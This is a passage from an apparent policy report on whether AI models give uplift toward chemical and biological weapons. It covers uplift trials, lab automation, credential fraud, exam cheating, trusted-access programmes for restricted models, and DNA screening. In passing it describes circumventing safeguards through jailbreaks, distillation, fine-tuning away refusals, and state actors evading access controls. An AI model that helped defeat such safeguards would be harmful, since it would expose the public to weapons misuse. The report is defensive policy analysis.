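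Planning an attack is more open-ended than answering questions. RAND found in a 2024 study that AI models from the summer of 2023 made no significant difference to the quality of biological attack plans, but those models are now several generations old. The largest recent study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In it, 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans, some with an unreleased AI model and some with an ordinary search engine. Technical specialists and experts on terrorism then scored the plans without knowing which people had used AI.

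Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, set a strict standard for material uplift. On at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The model made the least difference to the biological plans. After Amazon retrained the model and changed its filters, the researchers repeated the test, and the radiological plans no longer met the standard.

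The strict test avoids false alarms, but it can also miss real help. In the chemical plans, for example, AI improved some practical parts when people revised their work. It did not improve the science, even though specialists had rated the model's teaching as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical plans written with AI. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

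In 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous historical virus. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. An expert scored their plans, and nobody did laboratory work.

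The average scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but these averages describe the results poorly. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons.

The trial cannot fully support that conclusion because it had no internet-only group and so did not measure uplift. But the typical novice scored zero with either model, and a control group could not have scored lower. The exception, a person who scored 56, is more worrying because an attack needs only one capable person. With ten people per model, the trial was too small to show whether that person was lucky, unusually able or an early example of a result that will become common.

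Beam also shows the gap between a model's benchmark score and its users' performance. It answered 52% of questions correctly on a written test of practical virology, while experts managed about 21%. Yet nine of its ten users could not write a plan that earned any points. The comparison is not exact, because the planning task was harder than the test and the scoring was strict, but the gap is hard to explain unless novices fail to draw out much of the information the model can provide.

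Other developers have seen larger gains in planning. Zhang and colleagues note that novices with AI help did notably better in Anthropic's trials of planning to acquire a biological weapon, and that this result contributed to stricter safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025. Such trials have often had only eight to ten participants. They also use different tasks and scoring, so ratios from different companies can't be compared directly.

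### Trials with trained biologists

Experts have less to learn from AI, but they may be able to use more of what it tells them. They ask precise questions, notice wrong answers and already know how to work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI seems to speed up trained researchers but did little for the novices in their study. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also finds that how much AI helps may depend on how much the user already knows.

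The evidence comes mainly from developers' planning exercises. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that biologists with PhD-level training did nearly twice as well on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants, the experts with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those without it averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans had flaws that kept the assessors from judging them fully workable.

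These ratios are smaller than the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues measured in novices, but experts could still be the greater danger because they start from a much higher level. If, in a hypothetical case, AI raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 4% and an expert's from 30% to 55%, the novice would still almost certainly fail, while the expert would become more likely to succeed than not. A large ratio for novices can therefore matter less than a small one for experts, unless many more novices than experts want to try.

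AI may be most useful to people who are experts in a field other than the one they need help with. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how scientists from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. AI might have helped Aum Shinrikyo's chemists in this way when the cult tried to make biological weapons, though it would not have given them hands-on practice.

Credential checks work poorly against trained experts. A biologist or chemist already has a degree, a job and a plausible reason for asking technical questions, and would probably pass a check that stopped a novice. If AI helps experts more than novices, a check would still give access to some of the people who can do most with a powerful model, while mainly excluding people who can do little with it. It could still be worthwhile, because novices far outnumber experts and verified users can't act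 anonymously.

Researchers know least about what experts can do with AI in the laboratory. The trials with trained biologists assessed their plans, and the laboratory trials by Active Site and Los Alamos tested only beginners. METR expects expert trials to be substantially harder to run because experts cost more to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and research on dangerous subjects needs closer supervision. It urges researchers to start with pilot studies now, because experts working with AI could create threats that tests of novices would never reveal.

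### AI that operates the laboratory equipment

AI models have also begun to do some laboratory tasks without relying on a person's skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the software they needed to design pieces of DNA and to program a laboratory robot that moves small amounts of liquid. All eight did better than the median human expert on both tasks, and two got a perfect score on every attempt at the robot task.

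The experts were biologists who could also program, but the nine who did the robot task averaged 0.20 out of 1, a low score for the models to beat. Some of their mistakes were in the code rather than the biology. The comparison shows that models are better than most biologists at programming this kind of robot, which few biologists do every day, but it doesn't show that the models are better at biology in general.

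Liu and colleagues also tried the scripts on a real robot. A person set it up, gave OpenAI's o4-mini the locations of the materials and passed on any error messages, while a camera provided images of the layout. The model used the error messages to correct its code, and the robot then assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. Three is a small number, and the procedure was standard, with published instructions. But more than four-fifths of Active Site's novices had failed to assemble DNA, although they had to choose the right pieces themselves, whereas the supervisor supplied the pieces for the robot.

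Newer models can do more of this work. In the experiments described in *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a robot and other instruments, while people designed the experiments and worked at the bench. As at the AutoDNA laboratory in Shanghai, people were doing less of the work but still did some of it.

Robots change what the trials with novices can show about risk. Active Site measured what beginners could do by hand with advice on a screen. A beginner with access to a robot could skip some of the manual steps that stopped most of its participants, even if the advice were no better than in 2025. But few people own such equipment, and the beginner would still need someone to supply, stock and maintain it.

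## Forged documents and cheating in licensing exams

AI helps people do skilled work, but it also makes it easier to fake evidence that they are qualified to do it. A hospital that hires a nurse needs to know whether her licence is genuine, whether she is the person named on it, and whether she can do the job. It usually inspects the document, compares her face with a photograph, and relies on an exam that somebody else supervised. AI can help a dishonest applicant get past each of these checks.

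For preventing misuse, checking an applicant's identity documents and matching them to the applicant's face matters more than preventing cheating in the exam. Vetting searches the record under whatever name the applicant gives, so a person with a conviction can pass by posing as someone with a clean record. Exams don't test intent, so cheating in one mainly saves an attacker months of study.

### Fraud with AI-made documents and faces

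FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned in November 2024 that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings or videos that AI has generated or altered. Many of the reported schemes used altered or invented identity documents. A month later IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, warned that criminals were using AI to make fake driving licences and fake credentials for police, government and bank staff.

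The warnings show that this happens but not how often. Most of the numbers come from companies that sell identity checks. *The Professionalization of Fraud*, from one such company, Entrust, uses the company's own data for the year to August 2026. The rate of document fraud in that data fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, the lowest in eight years, but forgeries that take some skill to detect rose from about 2% of all forgeries to 40%. If both figures are right, convincing forgeries went from fewer than one in a thousand documents to about one in a hundred. A change this large in one year may partly reflect how the company grades forgeries.

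AI image tools do not explain most of the forged documents Entrust catches. Digitally altered documents fell from 57.5% of document fraud in 2024 to 28.4% in 2026, while physical counterfeits rose to 61.1%. Entrust's deepfake figures also do not show a steady rise. It detected one every three minutes in 2026, up 165% in a year, which implies about one every eight minutes in 2025. Biometric Update's *Deepfake attacks now occur every five minutes, Entrust report warns* gives a higher rate than that for 2024. Either deepfakes became rarer in 2025 or Entrust changed what it counts. More than 90% of the deepfakes it found in 2026 were in financial services, so they are weak evidence about professional licences.

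British figures come from Cifas, a non-profit that runs a national fraud database. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud in the first half of 2026, up 9% on a year earlier. Cases had fallen by 3% in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* reports that "false identity" cases fell by 35% in the first half of 2026, while impersonations using the victim's real address rose by 12%. Criminals therefore seem to be using real people's identities more and inventing new ones less. Cifas blames AI for some of the growth in fraud, but these totals do not show how many cases involved it.

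The evidence is better on how well automated checks detect forgeries. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security tested seven programs that check identity documents remotely, using fakes that its own investigators helped supply. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine documents. One program rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

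Programs that compare a selfie with a photograph did better, and 10 of the 16 tested met the minimum standard. But a match shows only that the two images contain the same face, so a good deepfake may also match.

### Borrowed licence numbers and forged prescriptions

Impostors have long evaded credential checks without AI. In August 2025 police in Florida arrested a woman who, they said, had treated more than 4,000 hospital patients under the licence number of a nurse with the same first name. She explained the different surname by saying she had recently married. The hospital asked for her marriage certificate but let her work without it, and so failed to discover that the licence, though genuine, belonged to someone else.

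Zholia Alemi worked as a psychiatrist in Britain for about 20 years after the General Medical Council registered her in 1995 on the basis of a forged New Zealand degree. Her case involved misuse as well as incompetence, because in 2018 a court convicted her of forging an elderly patient's will. It was discovered only after that conviction that she had no medical degree, and in 2023 another court sentenced her to seven years in prison for the deception. The council had to recheck about 3,000 other doctors who had registered by the same route.

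Harold Shipman was convicted in 1976 of forging prescriptions, and paper prescriptions are still easy to fake. A pharmacist may have little to check except a letterhead, a signature and a registration number. Since 2010 the Drug Enforcement Administration has allowed American doctors to prescribe controlled drugs electronically. Doctors must first prove their identity, then sign each prescription with two separate proofs, such as a password and a device. An AI-made image doesn't help forge that kind of signature. A criminal who gains control of a doctor's account can still send prescriptions that look genuine, so someone has to watch for prescriptions the doctor never wrote.

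### Cheating in written exams

AI models passed the main professional exams years ago. In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored about 297 out of 400 on the bar exam that most American states use, above the pass mark in all of them. OpenAI placed it in the top tenth of candidates, but the researcher Eric Martínez later found this too high and put it at about average among those who passed. Researchers at Microsoft found that GPT-4 beat the pass mark of the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points on practice questions. Today's models are far stronger, so a candidate who can secretly consult one needs to know very little to pass.

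Cheating is easiest in exams taken at home. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body with more than 500,000 students, introduced remote exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. Since March 2026 it has held exams in test centres, except in countries that have none. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cites only security concerns "as technology evolves", but Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports that its chief executive, Helen Brand, linked the decision to AI. ACCA also cancels the result of anyone who sits a remote exam in a different country from the one they booked.

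The LSAT, an admission test for American law schools rather than a licensing exam, returned to test centres in August 2026 after a cheating scandal in China. Krinsky writes in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that remote candidates were about 40% of the total but accounted for most of the scores withheld for review. A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely as an in-person candidate to have a score withheld. A withheld score does not prove cheating, and organisers may find remote sessions harder to interpret.

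Holding exams in test centres does not prevent cheating with AI. In November 2026, the top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam confessed to using AI and hidden electronic devices. *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026) reports that he answered 159 of 160 questions correctly in the first stage and scored 663 out of 800 in the written second stage. He also admitted cheating in the first stage of the public accountant exam. His near-perfect marks had caused months of speculation, according to The Straits Times (2026). Ordinary marks don't attract such attention, so nobody knows how many other candidates cheated in the same way.

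Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026) reports that South Korea's government began investigating 528 categories of qualification. The government also plans to ban cheaters from technical qualification exams for ten years instead of three and to raise the maximum prison sentence to five years. Jung's *Korea to raise ban for AI cheaters on licensing exams* (2026) reports that stricter supervision began with an exam for security instructors, where staff caught six violations among 11,554 candidates, or about one in 1,900. This low rate could mean that few candidates cheat, that the new checks deterred cheating, or that the checks missed most of it.

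American test centres already screen candidates for medical and accountancy licences with metal detectors, inspect their glasses and repeat these checks after every break. Han (2026), in *From metal detectors to eyeglass checks, US exams confront AI cheating*, found few public reports of cheating with smart glasses in major American exams, but the same uncertainty applies. Glasses with built-in AI are also becoming harder to tell from ordinary ones.

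### Why practical tests keep more of their value

In a practical test, an examiner watches the candidate do the work. A student pilot has to land the aircraft, and advice from a hidden device would be of limited help in a crosswind. Most of Active Site's novices failed at laboratory work even when they could openly use AI models, and an examiner in the room would have seen them fail. Supervised hours are even harder to fake in person, because the trainee has to perform in front of several colleagues for months.

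Coursework that candidates complete alone offers much less assurance. In November 2026 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, wrote to exam bodies about AI in assessments outside the exam hall and about wearable devices (Bauckham, 2026, *Letter to awarding organisations about misuse of AI and wearable technology*).

But people can forge records of supervised hours. In January 2023 American prosecutors charged 25 people over a scheme that sold more than 7,600 false nursing diplomas and transcripts from three Florida schools. The buyers had not done the required training, but about 2,400 of them passed the national nursing exam. The exam could not reveal the missing hours, so a licensing board would have had to ask the hospitals where the students had supposedly trained.

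Practical exams are expensive, and some regulators have given them up. Until 2020, new American doctors had to examine actors who played patients. The organisers suspended that test during the pandemic and abolished it in 2021, partly because of earlier complaints about its cost. Medical schools and hospital training programmes still observe trainees at work, but the licensing exam now takes place entirely on a computer.

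### Signed credentials, register queries and other repairs

Regulators and employers can make credentials harder to fake in several ways, each with its own costs:

| Repair | What it establishes | Cost in privacy | Cost in access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or digital signature | The issuer created this credential and nobody has altered it | The checker may copy more data than it needs | People need a recent document or a suitable phone |
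| Query to the issuing register | The licence exists and is in force | The issuer may learn where the holder is applying | Some foreign registers are slow or closed |
| Check in person | The person present resembles the photograph | Staff may keep fingerprints or palm scans | Travel, time and disability |
| Continuous monitoring | Nothing on record has changed since the first check | Long-term collection of records or behaviour | Errors can lock out honest users |

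To sign a credential digitally, the issuer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the credential's data, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a forger changes a single letter, the check fails, however convincing the document looks. This removes most of the advantage that AI gives forgers. A valid signature doesn't prove that the person presenting the credential is its owner, so someone still has to compare a face or ask for a secret code.

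Signed credentials can also protect privacy better than a photocopy. A pharmacist could prove that she holds a licence without revealing her home address, if the system allows it and the checker does not demand the full record. *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US Congress, the Treasury and the federal standards agency NIST are all promoting this kind of digital identity. Older documents will remain in use for years because many people have nothing else. *New ID type* (2026), a notice from the government's sign-in service Login.gov, says the service will soon accept driving licences stored on phones. The notice also extends remote checks to passport cards, partly to help people who have no passport book.

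An employer who queries a register can ignore the document and will also see suspensions that a certificate doesn't show. But a query would have stopped neither of the impostors described above. The Florida number belonged to a licensed nurse, and the General Medical Council's own register listed Alemi as a doctor. Registers need reliable checks when a person first joins, and employers need some way to match the entry to the applicant, such as a photograph that only employers can see.

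Checking people in person makes deepfakes much harder to use, though a good counterfeit ID card may still pass. Getting to a test centre is harder for some candidates than for others. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* quotes students who complained that ACCA had one centre in Northern Ireland and none in Devon or Cornwall, and one who faced a 280-mile round trip. The LSAT makes exceptions for some medical needs and for people who live more than 180 miles from a centre, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*. These exceptions mean that some exams are still taken remotely, and organisers have to supervise that smaller number more closely.

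Continuous monitoring looks for changes after the first check. Entrust found more fraud against existing accounts than against new ones in banking, payments and professional services, so a careful check at sign-up can miss much of the fraud. An employer can receive an alert when a nurse loses her licence, and a chemical supplier can ask a customer to confirm their identity again before an unusual order. Monitoring behaviour finds more but is more intrusive, and a change in someone's habits is usually innocent.

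These repairs can tie a purchase or a prescription to a real person, but they cannot show what that person plans to do. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, would have passed a perfect identity check at his laboratory. To find the warning signs, his employer would have had to search his medical records and private emails, which would have invaded his privacy far more than any of these repairs would.

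## Identity and credential checks for access to AI models

A chemist can turn away a stranger who asks how to make a bomb, and developers can train an AI model to do the same. Several leading developers now block the most dangerous requests by default but relax the block for people who can show who they are and why they need the answer. This practice, known as trusted access, checks credentials when people ask for knowledge, before they try to buy materials.

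### What the public can ask

Developers block dangerous requests mainly by training the model to refuse them and by running separate filters, called classifiers, that scan conversations and interrupt those that look dangerous.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only verified users can use Mythos 5.1. If a Fable user asks for help with professional research in the life sciences, the system passes the question to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Fable 5.1 can look for security flaws in software, but the system also redirects requests to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw.

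These filters make little difference to most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public version of the newest pair of models scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and the restricted version scored 75.3%. The filters do hinder people whose harmless questions resemble dangerous ones. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic reduced these false alarms by 85% for elementary biology and medical questions.

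Some users look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic commissioned outside tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks or any the testers missed.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a small firm tests banks' computer systems by trying to break into them, with the banks' permission, and wants Claude to help write exploits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and the firm needs the middle one, Red Team Access, which accepts only organisations.

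An administrator applies from the firm's own account. Anthropic asks for the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and for the applicant's photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie. A good forgery or deepfake might defeat this step, but the firm must also show that it does the work it claims. An established firm can show this with one outside proof, such as a testing accreditation. A smaller firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised qualifications, and a recent client reference or similar document.

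Evidence of past work is harder to fake than a company registration. Anders Breivik had a registered farming company, but he would have struggled to find a customer who could vouch for its work.

The firm also describes how it will use Claude and declares that it has certain security measures, including background checks on staff. Anthropic verifies the firm but relies on the firm's own statement that it has vetted its employees. American explosives law is stricter, because a federal agency checks the employees who will handle explosives.

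Anthropic aims to decide on an application within two weeks, though high demand has slowed its reviews. Once it approves a firm, an administrator can give access to as many as 75 people from the team named in the application. If the firm exceeds that limit, everyone who was given access loses it until the number is back within the limit.

The firm still needs a second approval, which takes about a week, before it can do client work such as testing a bank. Clients may receive only finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed, and they may not question the model themselves. This rule keeps an approved customer from reselling access to people Anthropic has never checked.

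Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default and has people review conversations that its automated systems flag. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, so Anthropic has less opportunity to spot misuse by their staff.

Approval changes only the cybersecurity filters. The biology filters stay in place, and users at every tier are forbidden from extortion and the mass destruction of data. In a letter to a customer that September, Anthropic (2026) said it would keep blocking work on ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The letter also offered a form for contesting blocks the customer thought were mistaken.

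If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw the firm's access at its "sole discretion". A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

### How the programmes compare

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that in April the company started expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants for the most specialised model may need further approval, which a commercial contract does not guarantee. The factors listed in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* include the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so the company is judging how useful an applicant might be as well as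 how dangerous.

OpenAI's biology rules are narrower. It offers trusted access only to organisations whose research fits their institution's mission (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). Scientists who need more can apply for GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that OpenAI opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026 (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026). In October, OpenAI added sponsored access for eligible university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*).

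A related scheme supports people who build defences against disease outbreaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops screening for DNA orders, among the first participants. OpenAI is also extending access to GPT-Rosalind to selected government partners and to CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. For cybersecurity, it had earlier given selected organisations access to Mythos models through Project Glasswing, and later added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The government's export controls also forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 for a time. Anthropic restored access for some American organisations after the government approved.

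Google started later but admitted organisations quickly. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot for governments and trusted partners. Flynn (2026) reports in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that Google launched the full Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* runs background checks on applicants, covering their security history and "record of ethical operations".

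| Programme | Who can apply | Reported size | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Individuals and organisations | Expanding to thousands of people and hundreds of teams (April 2026) | No use for customers or other outsiders |
| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | – | A named person must watch for insider threats |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Individuals (lowest tier) and organisations | About 150 organisations in one expansion of Glasswing | Separate approval for client work |
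| Anthropic, life sciences | Life sciences professionals | – | First participants enrolled with the US government |
| Google, cybersecurity | Organisations | More than 650 partners | Employers must track staff access and use |

The sizes are hard to compare because a single partner may be a government agency with a large security team, but they suggest that thousands of people can now use capabilities that developers consider too dangerous for the public. Each extra user helps defend something but also adds an account that someone could steal or misuse.

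### Private approval and state licences

State legislatures and licensing boards set the requirements for a medical licence, usually in public. AI companies write their own rules for who gets access and can change them quickly. Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three tiers in October 2026, and OpenAI can amend its biology terms by posting a new version online. The EU, by contrast, can take a year to list one new drug precursor. Speed matters when models improve every few months, but applicants have little say in the rules and little warning when they change.

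The difference is greatest when an applicant is refused. American states generally must give a rejected applicant a hearing, and the applicant can then go to court. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that New Mexico had wrongly kept a man out of its bar exam over old arrests and past membership of the Communist Party. Those constitutional protections bind governments, not private companies. Anthropic lets people reapply with better evidence, but Anthropic also decides the new application. OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend a customer without a refund.

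An applicant rejected by one AI company can apply to another, whereas a doctor refused a license by a state board can't apply to a different board in the same state. Competition between companies makes a mistaken refusal less damaging, but it also gives a dangerous applicant several chances. Companies could share the names of people they have turned away, but one company's error would then count against an innocent person at the others too.

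AI companies also earn money from the customers they approve, as drug wholesalers do from pharmacies. This gives them a reason to be lenient, although a well-publicised attack could cost them far more than any one customer pays. OpenAI's contract for cybersecurity users requires them to cover the company's costs if they break the rules and a third party wins damages. That gives employers a reason to supervise their staff, but it weakens OpenAI's financial reason to choose customers carefully.

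Outside reviewers have mostly examined the models rather than the decisions about who may use them. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute access to a cybersecurity model to test its abilities and safeguards. These tests can't show whether OpenAI approves the right people. The US government helps review each application for Anthropic's highest tier, but none of the three companies' programme rules provide for an independent auditor to review refusals.

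Independent researchers can get some access. Anthropic lets individuals apply for its lowest cybersecurity tier with a paid account and photo ID, and aims to answer within two days. It reserves the higher tiers for organisations. A biologist without an institution can't apply for OpenAI's biology tier. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower, considering only select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. These rules are convenient for the companies, because an employer can supervise its staff and answer questions about them, but they exclude the freelance researchers who find many software flaws and the amateurs who work in community laboratories.

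Applicants in poorer countries face further obstacles, including the cost of security certificates, managed devices and professional qualifications. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists the applicant's legal environment as a possible reason for refusal, including the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access. This concern is reasonable for a laboratory in a country whose government can force it to comply, but an honest applicant there can do nothing to remove the risk. Like the American controls on deemed exports, the rule applies regardless of the person's intentions.

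OpenAI is more open in biology, where it accepts applications to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* from around the world. Use is free, which removes one obstacle for a public health team with a small budget. Anthropic first released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, though it said it was working with the government to include others. Hospitals and utilities outside the favoured countries still need to defend themselves. If they can't get a restricted model, they may use an open-weight one, and then no developer monitors what their staff do with it.

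### Proposals for public standards

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, gives the US government a role in decisions about early access. It asks developers to let the government examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order because no public criteria define a trusted partner. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models the order covers and decides whether a model meets it.

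The article proposes that the federal standards agency NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Federally funded research centres would independently assess the government's standards for evaluating models, while security agencies would keep the final decision. A water company could then find out why it did not qualify and what to change. Independent assessment would add time and expense. Published criteria might also help impostors prepare their applications, but this seems manageable because Anthropic already publishes detailed requirements, and the useful ones depend on records that an applicant can't easily invent.

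Other proposals concern the release of models. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report growing calls for the government to review models and set safety standards, replacing today's voluntary consultations. CAISI could take on that role. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious security risks. Reviewers could require filters and identity checks as conditions of release, but someone would still have to decide who deserves access.

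A law could also require developers to verify users before answering certain questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* favours requirements that increase with a model's capabilities and apply across biological AI, including chatbots and specialised tools. In the United States, such a law could face a First Amendment challenge. A more modest law could let companies decide who gets access. It would make the system fairer, though not necessarily safer, by requiring them to explain refusals and pay for independent appeals.

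### Insiders, shared accounts and questions that add up

Trusted access is weakest against an insider, who has already passed the check. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, worked at the kind of institution that OpenAI's biodefence schemes are meant for. OpenAI requires approved biology customers to have channels for reporting misconduct, review who has access, name someone to watch for insider threats, and tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours.

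These duties help only if somebody notices a problem. In biodefence, a dangerous question may look exactly like a routine one. But records of a researcher's conversations could still help investigators after an attack.

Governments can also defeat credential checks. Bettelheim and Owens report that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved research on making dangerous viruses more potent. Anthropic did not think the cases showed an imminent threat, but it concluded that "state actors of concern" were routinely evading its access controls.

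Anthropic responded by calling for better evidence about users' institutions and for keeping data long enough to identify misuse. Evidence about institutions should help against individuals who pose as scientists, but it is less useful against a government, which can provide a real laboratory with real scientists and a plausible research programme. In that case, the company has to rely on intelligence about the laboratory and on what the laboratory's staff do after they gain access.

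Shared accounts weaken the link between the person who passed the check and the person who asks the question. OpenAI makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their approved accounts and forbids them to share access. Anthropic requires customers to replace API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days to limit the damage from stolen keys. From 15 December 2026, its lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. These rules do not stop an approved user from passing on an answer. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that identity checks will not prevent all misuse.

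In distillation, someone trains a new model on the answers of a better one, often using thousands of fake accounts. They can then release the new model without the original's safeguards. Anthropic has tightened its technical defences against this because one successful extraction could let people use a restricted capability without passing any later identity check.

A harder problem is that many harmless questions can add up to dangerous help. A student and an attacker may both ask how to keep cells alive or why an experiment failed. Anthropic deliberately lets the public ask about elementary biology, and most people would object if it didn't. But if Jia and colleagues are right about how much an attacker can do with basic laboratory skills, some of the help most useful to an attacker is also the hardest to restrict.

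Developers can look for patterns across a user's conversations, which is one reason they keep data. But each company sees only the conversations on its own service, just as a chemical seller sees only its own sales. American states addressed a similar problem by pooling prescription records. A pooled record of what people ask AI models would be far more intrusive, because it would include their illnesses, quarrels and private worries as well as any dangerous plans. Companies could share only the few accounts they have already closed for serious misuse, but that would not catch someone who divided a project among several services from the start.

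### How much time open-weight models leave

No identity check applies to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can train it further and weaken that refusal. Removing dangerous material from the training data helps only partly. The makers of Evo 2, a model that analyses and generates DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a later study in which researchers recovered some of the missing ability through further training, though the result was modest.

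Many specialised biology tools have no access barrier. The same review cites an assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those the assessors considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Tools with more potential for misuse were no harder to get than the others. Trusted access to chatbots therefore covers only some of the tools an attacker could use, although a beginner may need a chatbot's help to use the specialised ones.

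The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that general-purpose open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In December 2026 the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the strongest public models, and developers have unreleased models that are further ahead.

A rough comparison in virology gives a longer upper limit on the time open-weight models take to catch up. In early 2025, the best model scored 43.8% on a test of practical laboratory problems. Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI released in 2026, scored 52% on what appears to be a version of the same test. Open-weight models therefore took well under two years to match the earlier score, and another one may have done so before Beam.

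If a closed model first gives some kind of dangerous help in January and an open-weight model can do the same in July, access checks have delayed the spread of that capability by six months. After July, the checks still restrict access to newer and stronger capabilities, but they no longer keep the older one from anyone who can run the open-weight model. American chip controls might lengthen the delay, while distillation could shorten it.

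Benchmark scores may make the delay look shorter than it is, since most of the novices in Reflection AI's trial benefited little from the models they used. Running the largest open-weight models also takes expensive hardware, though people can rent it.

The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. In cybersecurity, they can use a restricted model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar one, which is the main purpose of Google's early access. Attackers can't use a repaired flaw against anyone who has installed the update. In biology, defenders can't remove people's vulnerabilities this way, and a vaccine usually takes much longer than six months to develop and distribute. A short delay is more useful there if governments and suppliers use it to work on controls that will still be effective once the knowledge is public, such as checks on who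 can order dangerous DNA.

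## Screening orders for synthetic DNA and laboratory services

Many companies make DNA to order. A customer uploads a sequence, the string of letters that describes the molecule, and the company builds the DNA and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and industrial enzymes, but someone could also use it to make a virus without obtaining a sample of one.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. An AI model may help with the design, but the designer still has to obtain the DNA. Like a permit check on someone buying explosive precursors, a check on the DNA order does not depend on expertise being scarce.

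### Licences to hold dangerous pathogens

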